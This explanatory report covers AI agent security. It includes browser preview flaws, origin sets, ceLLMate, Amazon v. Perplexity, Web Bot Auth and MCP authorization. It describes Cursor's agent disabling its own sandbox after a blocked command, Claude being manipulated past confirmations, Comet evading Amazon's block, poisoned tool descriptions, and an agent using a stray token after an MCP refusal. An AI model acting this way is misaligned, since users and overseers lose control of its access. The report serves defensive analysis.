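The local-file rule interferes with previews, because a web page under construction has to load its images and scripts from the project folder. Claude Desktop and VS Code therefore let a page read only the files in its own project. They didn't apply this limit to web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start, so a worker could read any file on the disk. Codex had no folder limit. In all three, a developer who clicked a link to a malicious file in a project could have SSH keys and access tokens stolen without noticing.

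In Copilot, a page could set the address shown in the address bar, and the program checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever demonstrated this with a false sign-in form displayed under GitHub's address. The agent's list of open tabs showed the same false address, so an agent that checked the list before typing a password would also have seen GitHub's address.

Cursor's agent read a command hidden behind a harmless-looking button and asked the developer to approve it by pressing a single key. The sandbox stopped the command at first, but the agent then disabled that protection and made a second attempt, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't succeed every time, but an agent shouldn't be able to switch off its own sandbox.

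Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the developer must first mark a project as trusted. In their view, anyone who trusts a malicious project has already accepted the danger. Weizman told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'" and the prompt protects nobody. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever has a commercial interest because it sells monitoring for AI agents, but he also finds the technical evidence well documented.

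Weizman has the better argument. A developer who trusts a project has agreed to let the assistant work on it, not to let a page in it read the whole disk. The two companies' own software confined pages to the project folder even after the developer had trusted the project, so the web worker bypassed a limit that the vendors had meant to enforce. Anthropic's position was also inconsistent, since it declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later.

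### Fewer logins, fewer sites

The simplest protection is to run the agent in a browser profile without the user's cookies. ChatGPT Atlas offered a logged-out mode until OpenAI retired the browser in August 2026, and Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* lists an isolated profile as the default for Brave's agent at the end of 2025. If planted text sends a logged-out agent to Gmail, the agent finds only a login page. But Ana's agent could no longer add the delivery date to her calendar, and much of what people want from a browser agent requires a login. She could log in to only her calendar in the separate profile, which would put one account at risk instead of all of them. Logging out also doesn't protect information she gives the agent, so if she pastes budget figures into her request, a malicious page may still get the agent to reveal them.

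Google limits the agent by origin instead. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which sort sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act. In Google's design, a component that doesn't see web page content decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. For Ana's request, the supplier's site would be read-only, the calendar would allow both reading and acting, and her mail would be in neither set. Text planted on the supplier's site could then mislead the model completely without giving it access to her mail. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. To stop attacks like the one on Atlas, the browser would also have to apply the sets to frames and hide any whose origin isn't included.

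Origin sets take away some of the user's flexibility. If the supplier's page links to a courier's website for the date, the agent has to get the courier's origin added or give up. If the component that decides on new origins approves too many, the sets grow until they protect little.

Within a permitted origin, the agent can do whatever Ana can. It could delete every event in her calendar or invite an outsider to a confidential meeting. Origin sets also don't help when a stranger's text and the user's private data share an origin, as they do in any mailbox. Origin sets would have stopped Comet from going from Reddit to Gmail, but an agent sorting Ana's mail could still obey instructions in a message somebody sent her.

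Asking the user to confirm actions covers some of these cases. According to Wiz, Anthropic's extension by default asked the user before publishing or sharing data and blocked high-risk sites such as banks, while Comet asked only about actions that a detector had flagged. Frequent confirmation requests slow the user down, but a detector that triggers fewer of them will miss some attacks.

LayerX's tests also found two weaknesses in how Claude handled confirmation. When the researchers kept sending messages of agreement, Claude eventually accepted them as the user's approval, even if it had asked for something more specific. Claude also refused to share a file, but clicked the "Share" button after the researchers changed its label to "Request feedback". A confirmation is therefore dependable only if the browser asks for it, outside the page and the conversation, and describes what the action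 will do instead of repeating the page's label.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

A browser can't easily determine what an action will do from the click alone, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from going directly to a forbidden site, it searched for the site and clicked the result.

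The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. The agent must cause such a request to change anything in the user's account, whichever buttons it clicks, and the request has a much more stable meaning than the click. On Amazon, for example, one kind of request displays the shopping cart and another places the order.

Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to the site with named actions such as "ViewCart" and "PlaceOrder". The site's developers or another trusted party, such as a company's administrator, write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition. For example, a policy might permit an order only if the total is at most $50. Because an agent could get around this limit by placing two orders of $49, ceLLMate can also count requests and permit only one.

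When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the sites the agent needs and the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. This model receives the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so text planted in a page can't influence its choice. The user checks the selection, which then stays fixed while the agent works. A Chrome extension compares every request with the policies and refuses access to sites unrelated to the task.

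Meng and colleagues tested the selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. The three models picked exactly the right policies for 201 to 207 of them. They did less well when they also had to fill in a value such as a price limit, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that required one. Some errors only prevented the agent from finishing, but others gave it permissions it didn't need.

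To test the enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or vote for it. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which is good evidence that the checks work even when the model has failed. The test is weaker evidence of how many real attacks the checks would stop, because all 12 required actions that the policies didn't allow.

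ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. An agent usually spends longer than the added delay waiting for its model.

The larger burden falls on websites, which would have to write sitemaps and keep them up to date. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions. If a sitemap omits an action or describes it wrongly, the user is no better protected than before. Zhou and Zhang note that the precision of this type of system in general depends on how well its policies match the requests it controls. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. Users have to be more specific as well, because the agent gets no access if they ask it to buy a coffee maker without naming a shop.

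An agent can still misuse the actions it is permitted to take. ceLLMate doesn't track where text comes from, so an agent that may comment on GitLab issues can put private code in a comment, as Noma's agent did with a private file on GitHub. ceLLMate's protection also depends on no other extension interfering with requests and on the task really coming from the user. If a rogue extension could type instructions into the agent's panel, as LayerX's did with Claude, the policies would be chosen to suit the extension's task, and Ana would have to notice this when the browser asked her to confirm them.

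## Amazon v. Perplexity: must a browser agent say that it is one?

Origin sets and ceLLMate's request checks limit a browser agent on behalf of its user. A website may also want to limit the agent, but it first has to know that the agent is there. Suppose Ana asks the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, to buy printer paper through her Amazon account. The agent uses her cookie, so its requests look to Amazon like Ana's own. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the August 2026 decision in the case as the first by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may legally access online platforms for their users.

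### How Comet shops

Comet has three parts, as *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) explains on behalf of Mozilla and other supporters of Perplexity's appeal. The browser and an agent called the Assistant run on Ana's computer, while the AI model runs on Perplexity's servers. When Ana asks for printer paper, the browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends Perplexity her instructions and a screenshot of the page. The model replies with the next step, such as clicking a button, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. The browser then sends Amazon another request with Ana's cookie.

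Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and according to the brief, Ana's password stays on her device. But the agent still impersonates Ana, so Amazon's log shows only that she bought the paper.

### The two companies' arguments

Amazon's best evidence is that Perplexity got around a block on its Comet browser agent. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had placed orders for customers in 2024 through Amazon accounts it managed itself, and had agreed to stop until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require. Perplexity declined, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the block.

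Amazon says it needs to know which agents are present so that it can monitor them and restrict harmful ones. It pointed to reports that planted text could hijack Comet. It also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. That complaint is weaker, because Ana chose to shop through Comet and can stop if it shops badly.

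Perplexity argues that the agent has the same rights as its user. In *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), the company wrote that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and visits websites with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. It compared Amazon's demand to denying people the right to hire an assistant. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads.

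Amazon has a reason to want to know about Comet that doesn't apply to a human assistant. Perplexity runs the same model for all of Comet's users and can change its behaviour for everyone at once. If a colleague sat at Ana's keyboard and ordered the paper for her, a mistake would affect one account, and few people would expect the colleague to tell Amazon who was ordering.

### Whose permission counts?

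Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking law. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Ana had given Comet permission to use her account, but Amazon had refused permission. The trial court had to decide whether Ana's permission was enough.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that a user's permission probably wasn't enough to authorize Comet's agent to enter the user's Amazon account. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the agent from Amazon while the case continued. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on the 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.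 Power Ventures had collected people's Facebook data with their consent and kept going after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the users' consent did not excuse this.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction eight days later and overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The judges reasoned that only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, and that the Assistant is a tool, whereas the law concerns access by a person. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't access it. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminals for letting Comet into their accounts.

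Since Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, the court didn't need to decide whether Ana's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. It limited the ruling to "access" under the CFAA and the facts before it, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that it expressly left other claims open. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon may therefore be able to act against Ana for breaking those terms, even though Perplexity designed the agent to conceal itself.

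It is debatable whether the software's location should settle who is responsible. Amazon's lawyer told the judges that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, replies that Perplexity could have put a smaller model on the user's computer, and that this would hardly have satisfied Amazon. But the same article points out that a vendor could send the browser commands unrelated to the user's request. The resulting traffic would also reach Amazon from Ana's computer. A better test would be whether the agent's actions follow from what the user asked for, although a court would need the vendor's records to apply it.

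### The lawsuit in December 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

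At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, also by Eslinger, reported that the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. Meanwhile, no injunction keeps Comet's agent out of Amazon's store.

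### Why a user-agent string proves nothing

Browsers identify themselves in each web request with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome, according to the complaint, and Amazon calls this a disguise.

Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string is poor evidence that Perplexity meant to hide the agent. Websites have long used these strings to withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers copy the names of popular ones. Educated Guesswork observes that Chrome's own string includes names associated with Firefox and Safari, and that Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string. Comet is built on the same open-source software as Chrome, so Perplexity had an ordinary reason to do the same. The update that evaded Amazon's block is much stronger evidence that Perplexity meant to hide the agent.

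An accurate user-agent string wouldn't have helped Amazon much either, because no credential backs it up. Any program can send any text, so a thief's program could send Comet's string as easily as Comet can send Chrome's.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that supplies the credential. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, put the idea forward in May 2025. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's operator keeps a private key to sign requests, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signatures. If Perplexity adopted it, a purchase would work like this:

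1. Perplexity publishes its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent sends a request to Amazon, Comet attaches a signature made with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site and the times at which it was created and will expire.
3. The request also states where to find the public key.
4. Amazon fetches the key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that the signature is genuine, current and meant for Amazon.
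5. Amazon decides what this agent may do.

A stranger without the private key can't produce a valid signature. Somebody who copies a signed request can't use its signature at another site or after it expires, and a site can demand a one-time value to stop them from repeating it at Amazon. This is a considerable improvement on a bearer token. But the signature only proves which operator's key signed the request. It doesn't prove that Ana wanted the paper, or that the agent wasn't following planted text. (Tokens that name both the agent and its user are the subject of a later section.)

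OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for websites, support the signatures. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops recognise shopping agents, on the same method. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. Late that year, Amazon's own cloud division added request signing to its AgentCore browser and signature verification to the AWS web firewall.

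Signing requests would be harder for Comet than for ChatGPT's agent, which ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could guard the key. If Perplexity put one private key in every copy of Comet, someone would soon extract it. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and have Comet request a signature for each site. Perplexity would then learn which sites the agent visits, but it already receives screenshots of the pages where the agent works. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives vendors another reason to favour agents that run on the user's computer, where signing is hardest. Wilson Sonsini advises vendors to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

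The table compares what Amazon could do about Comet's agent when it shops in Ana's account.

| What the agent sends | What Amazon knows | How Amazon could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's user-agent string | Someone is using Ana's session | Guess from its behaviour, or suspend Ana's account |
| A string that names Comet | The sender claims to be Comet | Block that name until the sender changes it |
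| A signature with Perplexity's key | Perplexity's key signed the request | Refuse requests signed with that key |

Amazon can reliably treat Ana and her agent differently only if the agent declares its identity, as in the last row. Amazon could then let the agent search and fill the basket but ask Ana to confirm any order to a new address. If researchers found a serious flaw in Comet, Amazon could suspend the agent's purchases while leaving its customers' accounts open. It could also find every order the agent had placed.

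However, no signature scheme can identify an agent that doesn't sign its requests. Amazon can't reject all unsigned requests, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs, so an unsigned agent that uses Chrome's user-agent string would still look like a customer. Web Bot Auth would therefore have changed the outcome only if Perplexity had been willing to use it, or if a contract or law had required it to.

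### Shutting out rivals

Perplexity has good reason to expect that Amazon would block its agent if the agent identified itself. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, objecting that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use the passwords in its secure storage without seeing them. But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and identifying Muse would not have satisfied that demand. Constantin quotes Amazon's spokesperson as saying that agents must respect a business's decision "about whether or not to participate".

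Amazon earns money from ads that an agent can ignore, and it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. McSherry and colleagues write that companies have tried for decades to use hacking law against comparison-shopping tools. A site that could require every program to identify itself might also exclude ad blockers, password managers or blind people's screen readers.

But hiding doesn't reliably protect an agent from being blocked. Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their help, so a vendor that relies on disguise has to keep changing it. An agent that is hard to tell from a customer is also hard to tell from a thief using that customer's account. Competition law could address exclusion more directly by limiting when a dominant shop may refuse a rival's agent. Signatures would help a regulator show that Amazon had refused a particular company's agent while admitting others.

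### Tracking the user

Declaring an agent's identity could expose users to tracking if each copy of Comet had its own key. Any site that Ana's agent visited could then recognise that key, even when she was logged out or had deleted her cookies, and sites could compare their records. A key shared by all of Comet's users would avoid most of this tracking. Amazon would learn that Ana uses Comet, but it already knows who she is from her login. A site where she hasn't logged in would learn only that the visitor uses Comet, though this could still help identify her if few of its visitors do.

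Hiding the agent's identity from websites doesn't protect Ana from the agent's maker, either. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that users allege Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and when they hadn't opened the Assistant. If that is true, Perplexity could track them across many more sites than Amazon could.

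The case for requiring an agent to identify itself is strongest when it acts inside an account, where it can spend money or reveal private records, and much weaker when it visits public pages. McSherry and colleagues recall that ProPublica's journalists used software that simulated an ordinary shopper to investigate Amazon's product rankings, and found that Amazon was hiding the best deals from many customers. If the software had been required to identify itself, Amazon could have shown it a different ranking.

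## The Model Context Protocol: how a plugin knows who is calling

Comet shops on Amazon through pages that Amazon built for people, so Amazon receives Ana's cookie but no information about the agent. Many services now also offer an interface for agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and by May 2026 it was the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A service that supports MCP provides a plugin, called a server in the protocol, which can require a token before it does anything.

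Suppose Ana wants the AI assistant on her laptop to read the draft budget through the document store's MCP server. The assistant application is the host. Inside it, a component called a client handles the connection to the store's server. If Ana adds a calendar plugin, the host starts another client for it. An authorization server, which may belong to the store or to a separate company that manages logins, logs Ana in and issues tokens. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships can cross several organisations, so each party has to know which of the others it is relying on.

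### One authorized connection

The latest revision of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Ana's request works like this:

1. The client asks the store's MCP server for the file without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the address of a document about the server and the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client fetches the document, which names the authorization server. It then looks up how to use that authorization server and records its exact name.
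3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, for example by giving a web address where its maker publishes a description of the program.
4. The client opens the login page in Ana's browser. Its request states the scope and the MCP server where it will use the token. It also includes a fingerprint of a secret that the client has just generated.
5. Ana logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code and, usually, the authorization server's own name. If the name differs from the one on record, the client stops.
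6. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not do this.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that it covers the operation.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the name check in step 5 among the July additions. A host may deal with many authorization servers, and without this check a malicious one could trick the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one.

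The July revision also deprecated an older method for step 3, in which clients register on the spot by supplying a name and a return address, and nobody has to prove who made the program. Clients can still fall back on it when an authorization server doesn't support published descriptions. An impostor can copy the assistant's name but can't publish a description at its maker's web address. The protection is weaker for programs on a laptop, because they often receive the code at a local address that any other program on the laptop could use. An impostor there could point to the real maker's description. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges this gap and recommends an extra warning on the consent screen.

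Clients should now also state their name and version in every request. This helps with debugging, but like a browser's user-agent string, it doesn't prove who is calling, so the server has to rely on the token. The protocol lets whoever runs the authorization server decide how it works, so the store's log might show Ana, her assistant or both.

### Servers on the user's own computer

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the host starts them as ordinary programs and exchanges text with them directly. The steps above don't apply to these servers. Under the specification, they should instead take their credentials from the environment, which usually means keys in environment variables.

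If Ben installs a local server for GitHub, it runs under his account on the laptop and can normally open any file he can. It reads his GitHub token from an environment variable and attaches it to its requests, so GitHub attributes those requests to Ben. The server doesn't authenticate its caller, because only the host that started it can send it messages. That is reasonable as long as Ben trusts both the host and the server. But no authorization server limits what the local server may do on the laptop, and an approval screen for its tools wouldn't stop its own code from reading Ben's SSH keys.

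The NSA nevertheless recommends a local server for private data, because the data then doesn't have to pass through a plugin operator's computers. It also recommends sandboxing, with the operating system denying each tool access to any files and networks it doesn't need. A local server protects Ben from a careless operator, but without a sandbox it exposes him to badly written or malicious code. A remote server can reach only what its token covers.

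### A token issued for a different server

Suppose Ana's company uses one authorization server for all its plugins. Her assistant connects to the finance department's MCP server and to another that books meeting rooms. The room-booking server receives a token in Ana's name with every request. If the finance server accepted any token that the authorization server had signed and that had not expired, whoever ran the room-booking server could send it Ana's token and read her files.

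The audience of a token is the service that should accept it. MCP clients must name that service when they request a token, and MCP servers must reject any token that the authorization server issued for a different service. The finance server would then refuse the room-booking token, even though it is genuine and belongs to Ana. Asana, which makes project-management software, issues tokens for its MCP server that don't work with its ordinary API, so a thief could use a stolen token only through that server.

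*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as turning lessons from confused audiences and confused deputies into firm requirements. But the check also depends on authorization servers recording the audience in the token, and some may not support this, according to the protocol's security rules. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) reports that many implementations still leave out the audience request and the check. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the report is plausible because a server that skips the check works normally for honest users, and its developers may not notice until someone misuses a token.

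### A token passed along to another service

An MCP server often has to call another service. Suppose a software firm offers a plugin that draws charts from files in Ana's document store. The plugin could forward the token it received from her assistant to the store. This saves its developers a good deal of work, because the plugin needs no credentials of its own for the store.

The protocol forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. The authorization server issued the forwarded token for the plugin, and if the store accepts it, the store's log may show Ana's assistant making a request that the plugin made. A store that checked audiences would reject the token anyway, but the ban still matters because many older services don't check, and a service that does might stop checking to keep such a plugin working.

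Instead, the plugin must act as a client of the store and get a separate token from the store's authorization server. Token exchange, covered in a later section, is one way to do this while keeping Ana's name on the request. The store can then distinguish the plugin from the assistant and withdraw the plugin's access without affecting anything else. However, the plugin's operator may hold tokens for every customer's files, which makes the operator as attractive a target as a hosted credential proxy.

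### An old consent for a new client

The separate token creates another problem if the chart plugin is registered with the store under only one name. Suppose the store accepts only programs that its staff have registered by hand, and the plugin has a single registration, "chart-plugin". But the plugin accepts connections from many assistants, and any program can register with it on the spot.

1. On Monday, Ana connects her assistant to the plugin. The plugin sends her browser to the store, where she lets "chart-plugin" read her files. The store saves a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again.
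2. On Thursday, an attacker registers a program with the plugin and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. Ana follows a link from the attacker that starts a connection for this program.
4. The plugin sends her browser to the store under its usual name. The store finds the cookie, concludes that Ana has already approved "chart-plugin", and skips the consent screen.
5. The store gives the plugin access to Ana's files. The plugin completes the connection by sending a code of its own to the return address of the program that started it.
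6. The attacker's program exchanges this code for a token and can read Ana's files through the plugin.

The plugin is a confused deputy. It uses Ana's permission to read her files on behalf of someone who has no permission to read them. The consent Ana gave on Monday covered only requests from her own assistant.

The other protections don't help. The final token names the plugin as its audience, so the audience check succeeds. The plugin forwards no token, so it complies with the passthrough ban. The attacker's program started the connection, so the attacker also has the secret that protects the one-time code. The store can't detect the fault, because every assistant that uses the plugin reaches the store under the same name.

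Only the plugin can detect that a new program is making the request, so the protocol requires a proxy like this one to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before sending them to the other service. With that check, Ana would have seen a screen from the plugin on Thursday about a program she didn't recognise. Docker's approvals had the same gap when they covered a service without recording which kit had made the request.

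Ana might still click "allow", especially if the attacker has given the program a familiar name. The store could treat each assistant as a separate client and show its own consent screen again, which would give her a second chance to notice. Published client descriptions make this more practical because the store's staff would no longer have to register every program by hand.

### Two plugins in one conversation

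These rules protect the connection between one client and one server, but a host usually connects to several servers, and the same model reads what they all send. Every MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language to guide when the model uses them. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious plugin to an assistant that also had a trusted WhatsApp plugin. The malicious plugin's tool descriptions led the assistant to fetch the user's WhatsApp messages and reveal them.

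The malicious plugin needed no access to WhatsApp. The trusted plugin received the request from the client that the user had approved, so a token check would have found nothing wrong. The malicious plugin had also shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. According to the NSA, plugins can often change what they do or what data they use without needing the user's approval again. A host could prevent the switch by saving the approved descriptions and asking the user again if they change.

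An assistant can also call the wrong plugin. The NSA reports that two servers may offer tools with the same name, and that clients often can't specify which one they want. If Ana's assistant has two tools called "summarise", it could send the draft budget to the wrong company. The authorization steps establish who the client is and which server a token is for, but the host still has to keep each tool tied to the server that offers it.

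### Asana: other customers' data

A plugin can also return the wrong data to a caller it has identified correctly. Asana launched an optional MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June the company discovered a bug that could have let the server's users see other organisations' data.

In its quarterly report for the three months to 31 July 2025, Asana attributed this to a flaw in how it had implemented the feature. It wrote that certain customers' data had "potentially" been accessible to other users, but gave no number. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that roughly 1,000 customers were affected. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes an email in which Asana told customers that the exposure did not result from a hack. The exposure was limited to the projects, teams and tasks within an MCP user's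 own permissions. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. It offered them logs to check for exposure and asked them to delete any data they had received that wasn't theirs. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand when the server returned on 17 June. This let each customer decide whether to use the feature again. Asana called the outage "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, according to the status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

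Neither the investor report nor the email explains what was wrong in the code, so it is hard to say whether any MCP rule would have prevented the exposure. The audience check probably wouldn't have, because a user could hold a valid token for Asana's MCP server and still receive another company's tasks if the server looked up the wrong records.

A second check in the database would be more dependable. The database could compare the organisation in the user's token with the organisation that owns each record, and refuse access if they differed. A mistake in the plugin would then produce an error message instead of another organisation's project plan. This works only if the user's identity reaches the database. If the plugin uses one account with access to every customer's records, only the plugin controls which records each user gets.

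### A limit on one route

A limit on an MCP connection applies only to requests made through that connection. If an assistant can find another credential for the same service, it can act with that credential's permissions.

Suppose Ben's assistant has an MCP token that lets it read three projects, and a settings file contains an old API token that allows editing 60. The MCP server correctly rejects the assistant's request to edit a project. The assistant then finds the API token and sends the same request to the service's ordinary interface, which accepts it. An administrator who checked only the plugin's settings would not know that the assistant could edit any projects.

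This can happen without an attacker. Agents are useful because they try another method after an error, and the refusal doesn't show whether the limit was deliberate or a fault in the plugin. Better instructions might help, but removing the other credential is more reliable. Ben could keep the settings file out of the assistant's sandbox, as with his saved GitHub login, or cancel the old token. The service could also give the assistant its own identity and apply the same limit to it on every interface, though this fails if the assistant can still find a credential in Ben's name.

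Asana's separation of tokens doesn't solve this problem. It stops an MCP token from working on the ordinary interface, but can't stop an assistant from using another token that works there.

### What the NSA asks for

The NSA's guidance criticises both the protocol and the way developers use it. MCP makes authorization optional, and many implementations don't authenticate callers. Those that do often don't separate permission to read data from permission to create, change or delete it. The protocol has no standard way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, and it relies on bearer tokens without fully specifying how to renew and revoke them. The guidance also cites GitHub's MCP server, to which users gave blanket access to private and public repositories.

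Its recommendations put most of the work on the organisations that deploy MCP:

- Separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and control access to the second group explicitly.
- Send outgoing connections through a filter that permits only specific addresses and methods.
- Check the inputs of every tool call, and treat each tool's output as untrusted when another tool or model receives it.
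- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later.
- Log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of MCP servers, patch them, and scan the network for any that are unauthorized or require no login.

The last item matters for identity because a forgotten server may answer anyone who can reach it. The NSA gives the example of a weather plugin that a developer deploys without restrictions and someone later adapts to handle sensitive data. A public weather service doesn't need to identify its callers, which is a fair reason to keep authorization optional, but the protocol doesn't require developers to add it when the data becomes sensitive.

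NSA (2026) released the guidance on 20 May, about ten weeks before the current revision of MCP. The revision tightened the handling of authorization servers and client registration, but authorization is still optional and short-lived tokens are only recommended. The listed changes do not include signed messages. The revision also documents a common way to trace a request through several systems, which could help an auditor who has logs from all of them.

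The NSA quotes MCP's documentation, which says the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true of any protocol, since written rules can't make a server's code follow them. But customers can test a plugin against a mandatory rule, and the NSA has good reason to want more mandatory rules.

### Broad scopes and repeated consent

Users complain about both broad MCP permissions and frequent consent screens. Scopes are often too broad, as with GitHub's server, but narrowing them usually adds consent screens, which people learn to approve without reading.

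Part of the problem is how a client chooses its first scopes. If the server's refusal names the scope the request needs, the client should ask for that scope. Otherwise, it asks for every scope in the server's published list. Under the protocol, this list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a developer publishes all the server's scopes there, clients will request all of them at the first login.

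Model Context Protocol (2025) lists step-up authorization among the changes in the revision of 25 November 2025, under the name "incremental scope consent". Ana's assistant can start with permission to read files. If she later asks it to correct a figure in the draft budget, the server refuses and replies that the change needs `files:write`. The assistant then requests a new token, and Ana sees a consent screen when she can best judge whether write access is necessary. Servers should ask for all the permissions an operation needs at once, so that she doesn't get several screens for a single correction.

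Step-up authorization grants permissions only when they are needed, but doesn't remove them afterwards. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a client request its earlier scopes together with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. Suppose Ana lets an assistant read files at 9:00, write them at 11:00 and share them with outsiders at 14:00. At 15:00 she asks it to summarize a supplier's document. The task requires only reading, but the assistant has all three permissions while it processes text that an outsider wrote. A client could request a fresh read-only token for each task, but users would then see more consent screens.

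A scope such as `files:write` also typically covers every file that Ana can change. The protocol lets a server determine the necessary scopes from the details of a request, so a store could offer a scope that covers only the draft budget. The protocol doesn't require this, and the store's developers would have to build it.

Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension, reduces the number of consent screens. Employees log in to their company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts, and an administrator decides there which clients may connect to which servers. If 200 employees each used the same two assistants with the same ten MCP servers, individual consent would require 4,000 approvals. The administrator would instead decide on 20 combinations of assistant and server, and could cancel any of them for everyone at once.

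This arrangement is probably better for a company. An administrator has more time than Ana to examine a plugin, and an attacker's newly registered program would not be on the approved list. But a careless decision would affect all 200 employees, and they might not see a screen that could have made one of them suspicious. The extension works only with authorization servers that accept the company's identity provider, and it doesn't help people who use assistants at home. It also doesn't narrow scopes, so the administrator may approve "all files" for everyone.

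## ServiceNow: one agent serving many users

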